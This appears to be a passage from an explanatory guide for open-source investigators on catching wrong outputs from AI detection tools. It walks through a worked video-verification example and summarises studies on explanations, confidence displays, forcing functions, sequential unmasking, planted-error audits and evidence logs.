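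2. **Look for the earliest copy.** The Telegram clip turns out to be a phone recording of a monitor. A search finds a sharper copy from 20 minutes earlier, without the radio voice or the red arrow in the Telegram version. Someone has edited the clip.
3. **Establish the place and time.** A colleague matches a minaret and a water tower to satellite images. Shadows fit mid-afternoon, and two unconnected residents posted videos of the same smoke from other streets that day. One of them sends the team an original file.
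4. **Run detectors that suit the material.** The team has tested two general video tools on older footage from the region. One flags the Telegram clip, and its map of suspicious areas highlights the arrow. Neither flags the sharper copy.
5. **Examine the voice separately.** A specialist compares it with the only two verified recordings of the commander, both of them short. A speaker of the local dialect finds the wording plausible. But the radio distorts the voice, and nobody has tested the comparison software on radio recordings.

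The team can now answer each question at the strength its evidence allows:

| Question | Finding | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did a camera record the scene? | Very likely | Independent videos show the same smoke |
| Did someone edit it? | Yes | The Telegram version has added sound and an arrow |
| Does it show Darsa on 14 May? | Yes | Landmarks, shadows and dated videos agree |
| Is the voice the commander's? | Inconclusive | Few samples, and no suitable test for radio sound |

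A single label of "authentic" would have made the added voice seem as credible as the real explosion, and "fake" would have discredited footage of a real attack. The findings also don't establish who bombed the market, because the only evidence of the commander's role in this example is a voice that someone added later.

If the team had found only the recording of the monitor, the first finding would probably have been inconclusive as well. Geolocation might still have identified the town, but a forger can copy a real skyline, and the detectors would have had little of the original file to analyze.

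"Inconclusive" is the right answer when the remaining evidence would fit either explanation. This can happen when the file is too degraded, when nobody has tested the tool on similar material, or when no reviewer knows the language. Roca and colleagues use a third label, "inconsistent", for cases that experts couldn't resolve for such reasons. Their label "likely-authentic" means that experts found no evidence of AI manipulation, which is only weak evidence of authenticity if the file has lost most of its traces.

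A finding isn't inconclusive just because two detectors disagree if other evidence settles the matter, as the independent videos did in Darsa. An analyst also shouldn't translate "inconclusive" into "50% fake", which looks like a measurement. Readers may take "inconclusive" as a hint of forgery, so the report should explain what the team tried and what could settle the question. In this case, that would be the original radio recording or longer samples of the commander speaking over a similar radio.

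## Which procedures help analysts catch a wrong output?

The analyst of the Darsa clip separated her questions before running a detector, so a flag on the red arrow couldn't mislead her about the explosion. Many reviewers see the tool's answer first and need help to doubt it when it is wrong. Among the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, remedies for this problem improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. The more promising remedies make the analyst check something or commit to a view, which takes time.

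### Explanations and evidence

Many developers hope that explanations will help people notice a machine's mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a US law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words behind the answer.

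On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighting reached 88%. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were a partial exception, because when the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasons did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were on ones that people found easy, so participants may have learned to discount the AI. Having a person instead of software choose the highlighting made no significant difference to accuracy, so poor explanations can't be the whole problem.

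An explanation of this kind is an argument for the answer, and a good one can convince an analyst even when the answer is wrong. The tie-break avoids this because the second analyst judges without hearing the argument. It usually worked better than advice that came with an explanation.

Links to sources seem to help more than explanations do. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on a chatbot, while sources helped people reject its wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that participants in that experiment opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. In that paper, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tried putting the evidence on the same screen as the answer.

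The study's 208 participants, none of them experts, each saw eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and two evidence documents that participants could click to open. They could use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third got no real explanation.

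| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but explanations clearly led fewer people to open all the evidence. Only three participants opened none of it, which suggests that people will check a source if it is one click away. Because every group had the evidence, the experiment can't measure how many wrong verdicts the evidence helped people catch. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability, so an investigator needs the source's name as well as the passage.

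Professional fact-checkers ask for much the same thing. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten of them on five continents. The fact-checkers wanted to see which sources a tool had searched, with what terms, and which passage, video frame or second of audio had led to its verdict. They need these details because they publish their own steps so that readers can repeat them. One described a tool that linked to a 20-page technical paper, which was transparent but no use to a journalist. Several, including some who worked in languages other than English, wanted to know what data developers had trained the tools on.

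Ten interviews are good evidence of what fact-checkers want, but not that getting it would make them more accurate. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which written explanations helped lay people identify false information but didn't help journalists. A team can still apply the interviewees' standard when it chooses a tool. For example, it could choose a program that marks the two seconds where it detects a splice, so that an analyst can listen to them, over one that reports only "signs of manipulation detected".

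### Displayed confidence

Several of the fact-checkers didn't know how to interpret a tool's confidence score. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another had been about 50% sure that an item was AI-generated and said the tool's score made him more confident. Relying on the score in this way is reasonable if it is calibrated for similar material, but many scores aren't.

People respond to displayed certainty even when it is unrelated to accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues made wrong verdicts equally common at high and low certainty. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

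Calibrating the score may not be enough to change decisions. Nizri and colleagues showed people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity, then ran a similar test with loans. Their explanation draws on prospect theory, an account of how people make choices under risk, in which a stated probability *p* feels like:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers used a γ of 0.71 for Americans, which means a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 5% feels like about 11%. They adjusted the displayed numbers to offset this distortion. People's decisions then followed the predictions more closely than with calibrated scores alone, but their stated trust in the model didn't change.

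Analysts can follow a prediction more closely without making fewer mistakes, and an investigator shouldn't put a deliberately altered probability in a case file. It would be safer to show the test result behind the number, such as "of 50 local videos with scores like this, 40 were fake".

A single generated answer can contain several claims, some much less reliable than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word, with less certain words in darker red.

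Colouring the words made people agree with the chatbot more, by about six points both when it was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Scores for each reasoning step didn't increase agreement, but people seemed to rely on them instead of checking. Web searches fell from about 34% of questions to 25%, and people opened fewer links. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. The researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty differently in each version, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these differences.

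Doing fewer searches could be the most serious drawback for an investigator, because a chatbot's estimate of its own uncertainty is still the chatbot's output. Low confidence is more useful when it prompts a specific action, such as sending the sentence to a human translator.

### Making people think before they accept

*Cognitive forcing functions* are steps that interrupt a quick judgement and prompt a more careful one, such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and rules that require a doctor to consider an alternative. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation. In *To Trust or to Think*, the best-known test of these steps with AI advice, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement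 with a similar flavour.

A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its advice at once. Others had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
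|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who were forced to think were right more than three times as often as people who saw its advice at once, but still much less often than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was correct, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once and about 67% with forcing, so forcing seems to have led them to reject some good advice. An investigator might accept that tradeoff when naming a perpetrator but not when sorting posts.

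Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those two differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who trusted the AI more did worse on the meals it got wrong. A team that chooses software based on analysts' preferences could therefore choose the version that lets more errors through.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy mental effort with people who don't. Both groups got much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11%, while the other group's change, from 3% to 6%, could be due to chance. A forced pause may therefore not help everyone on a team equally.

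The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 1,000 posts would take more than eight hours, so a team would do better to have analysts answer first. That also records their judgment before the tool can influence it.

### Controlling the order of information

Forensic scientists have developed a stricter version of answering first. After the false fingerprint match in the Madrid bombing case, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*, gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier. The experts didn't recognise the prints and were told that they were the mistaken Madrid pair. Three now said that the prints didn't match, one couldn't decide, and one stood by the original conclusion. Five people are too few to establish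 how often this happens, but each expert was judging the same prints as before, and only the background information had changed.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015) proposed *linear sequential unmasking* in *Context Management Toolbox*. An examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner then receives other information in stages and documents any change of mind and the reason for it. A later version, which also covers work other than comparisons, puts the most objective and relevant information first and the most biasing last. An open source team can hold back a machine's output until one of the later stages.

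Suppose a team has a photograph of a metal fragment from a field near Kerat, an invented village. A detector has labelled the fragment a cluster submunition (a bomblet), with a score of 0.91.

1. **The photograph alone.** The analyst sees the fragment beside a ruler, without the caption or score. She records a narrow tube with three fins and writes: "Mortar tail or submunition, low confidence."
2. **Reference pictures.** A colleague shows her six munitions without saying which one the detector chose. She finds the mortar tail closest and raises her confidence to moderate.
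3. **The detector's output.** She now learns about the label and the score. The submunition in question has four fins. She goes back to the photograph, finds no sign that a fin has broken off, and keeps her answer.
4. **The caption and a witness.** The caption blames the air force, and a witness remembers a plane. She records both, but neither changes the number of fins.

If she had seen the score first, she might have assumed the fourth fin was missing. Her early note gives her a specific discrepancy to resolve, though it doesn't prove the detector wrong. If the caption had changed her mind at the fourth stage, the record would show that her identification depended partly on the caption. The team then couldn't count the two as independent evidence that the air force had used cluster munitions.

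This procedure takes longer and requires somebody to hold information back, although software can hide a score until the analyst has entered her view. She also needs some context from the start, such as where a post's author comes from if she has to translate it. The evidence that early information biases examiners is stronger than the evidence that the full procedure reduces errors in casework, so its benefit for investigators is plausible but unmeasured. The procedure makes most sense for the few items that will support a finding.

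### Practice, planted errors and audits

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, tested whether feedback makes people better at spotting fakes. They showed 110 people 40 videos, half of them deepfakes, and gave the correct answer after each judgement. They then showed the same videos again in a different order, and later repeated the procedure with 40 videos from a second collection. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on the first collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the second.

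The gains were small even though the participants had already been told every answer, and they still got almost a third of the videos wrong. They missed fewer fakes the second time but called just as many real videos fake. They changed their minds about 28% of the videos in the first collection and 33% in the second, sometimes from right to wrong. Their confidence was about 12 points higher than their accuracy. The experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of seeing a video twice, and nobody tested whether the gains carried over to new videos, as an investigator would need.

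Learning about a tool's mistakes may be more useful than general practice. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's rare failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely. Analysts who use a detector could likewise practise on false flags and misses their team has collected from it. This is a better use of time than a talk about automation bias, and it could also help put into practice the EU requirement that overseers remain aware of that bias.

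Analysts can also become less alert after training, particularly when a tool is usually right. A supervisor can test for this by planting items with outputs known to be wrong in the ordinary queue. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced how often people missed rare targets.

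Suppose a supervisor plants 20 wrong outputs and an analyst catches 15. The 95% Wilson interval for her catch rate runs from 53% to 89%, which is too wide to compare her with a colleague. If she catches 75 of 100, the interval narrows to between 66% and 82%. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, because obvious mislabels would inflate her catch rate. The supervisor must also keep a separate list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone exports the data, or one could end up as evidence.

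A fair audit samples both the outputs an analyst accepted and those she overrode. If a second analyst reviews only the overrides, the audit will find good advice that the first analyst ignored but none of the errors she accepted. In a hypothetical month, an analyst accepts 900 outputs and overrides 100. An audit of the overrides might find that 60 were right and 40 were wrong, a net gain of 20 correct answers. But if 5% of the accepted outputs were wrong, she also let through 45 errors, which that audit would miss. The auditor should judge each item before seeing what the analyst or the tool decided.

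### Records that let someone else check

None of these checks works without a record of what the tool produced and what the analyst thought. The *Berkeley Protocol* is guidance, not law, but it asks investigators to document their work so that others can understand and assess their methods. They should also keep a chain of custody (a record of who has handled an item) and test more than one explanation of what happened. An annex lists points to consider when validating a new tool. The protocol doesn't prescribe a log for AI assistance, so a team has to design its own. For the Kerat fragment, it might look like this:

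| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the fragment part of a cluster submunition? |
| Tool and version | Munition detector 2.3, run on 9 June |
| Input | Hash of the original photograph and of the cropped copy |
| Settings | Threshold of 0.7 |
| Output | "Submunition", 0.91, with a saved copy of the full result |
| Analyst's prior view | Mortar tail, moderate confidence, recorded before she saw the output |
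| Decision and reason | Rejected: three fins instead of four, and no sign of a break |

With a chatbot, the team should also save the full instructions and the complete reply, because companies can change an online tool without notice and the team may then be unable to reproduce an earlier result. Analysts should record why they accepted an output as carefully as why they rejected one. If the only reason given is that the tool was confident, a later reader would conclude that nobody had checked anything else.

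American courts may soon need similar information. In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for public comment. The rule would cover machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. A judge could admit the output only if it met the Rule 702 standard for experts, which requires sufficient facts or data and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

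The comment period closed on 16 February 2026. The proposed rule still needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress must have time to object, so it couldn't take effect before December 2027. It concerns evidence that a party openly presents as a machine's output, so it wouldn't settle whether a disputed video is a deepfake. If a detector result reached an American court, the detector's version, settings and local test results would help the investigator show that the method was reliable and that the team had applied it properly.

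### Is the tool answering the right question?

All of these remedies are meant to help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that this goal is too narrow for many real decisions. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI which of two paths to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker is hurt after slipping on the wet ground. The hiker was right to trust the answer about distance, but might have done better to ask about shelter, wait or turn back.

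They argue that adjusting trust works when people know the possible answers and can eventually find out which was correct. In less settled problems, people may also have to decide what their goals are, which options exist and how to choose between them. If a tool offers one answer to accept or reject, those decisions have already been made for them.

A program that can only attribute an attack on a village to rebels or bandits cannot identify the army as the attacker. A detector can correctly find that a clip contains no AI-generated images even though the caption names the wrong war. In both cases, an analyst who trusts the tool exactly as much as its accuracy warrants could still publish a false account.

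The objection has limits, some of which Benk and Sokol acknowledge. It is hard to call a decision good if the result was disastrous, even if the process was sound. They don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they haven't tested an alternative. Investigators also break large questions into smaller ones with definite answers, such as whether a crater is more than 40 feet across or whether two videos show the same minaret. For those questions, an analyst still has to know how often the tool is wrong.

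The wording of a task can affect whether analysts look beyond the tool. In early tests of their fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and the first three testers often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study the AI's influence, so they asked instead whether to use its prediction and added a time limit. The next two testers paid the AI more attention. Five testers don't prove much, but investigators usually want analysts to concentrate on the evidence, as the first three often did. The team's forms should have analysts record what the evidence shows before they say whether they accept the output, and should let them answer that the tool was given the wrong question.
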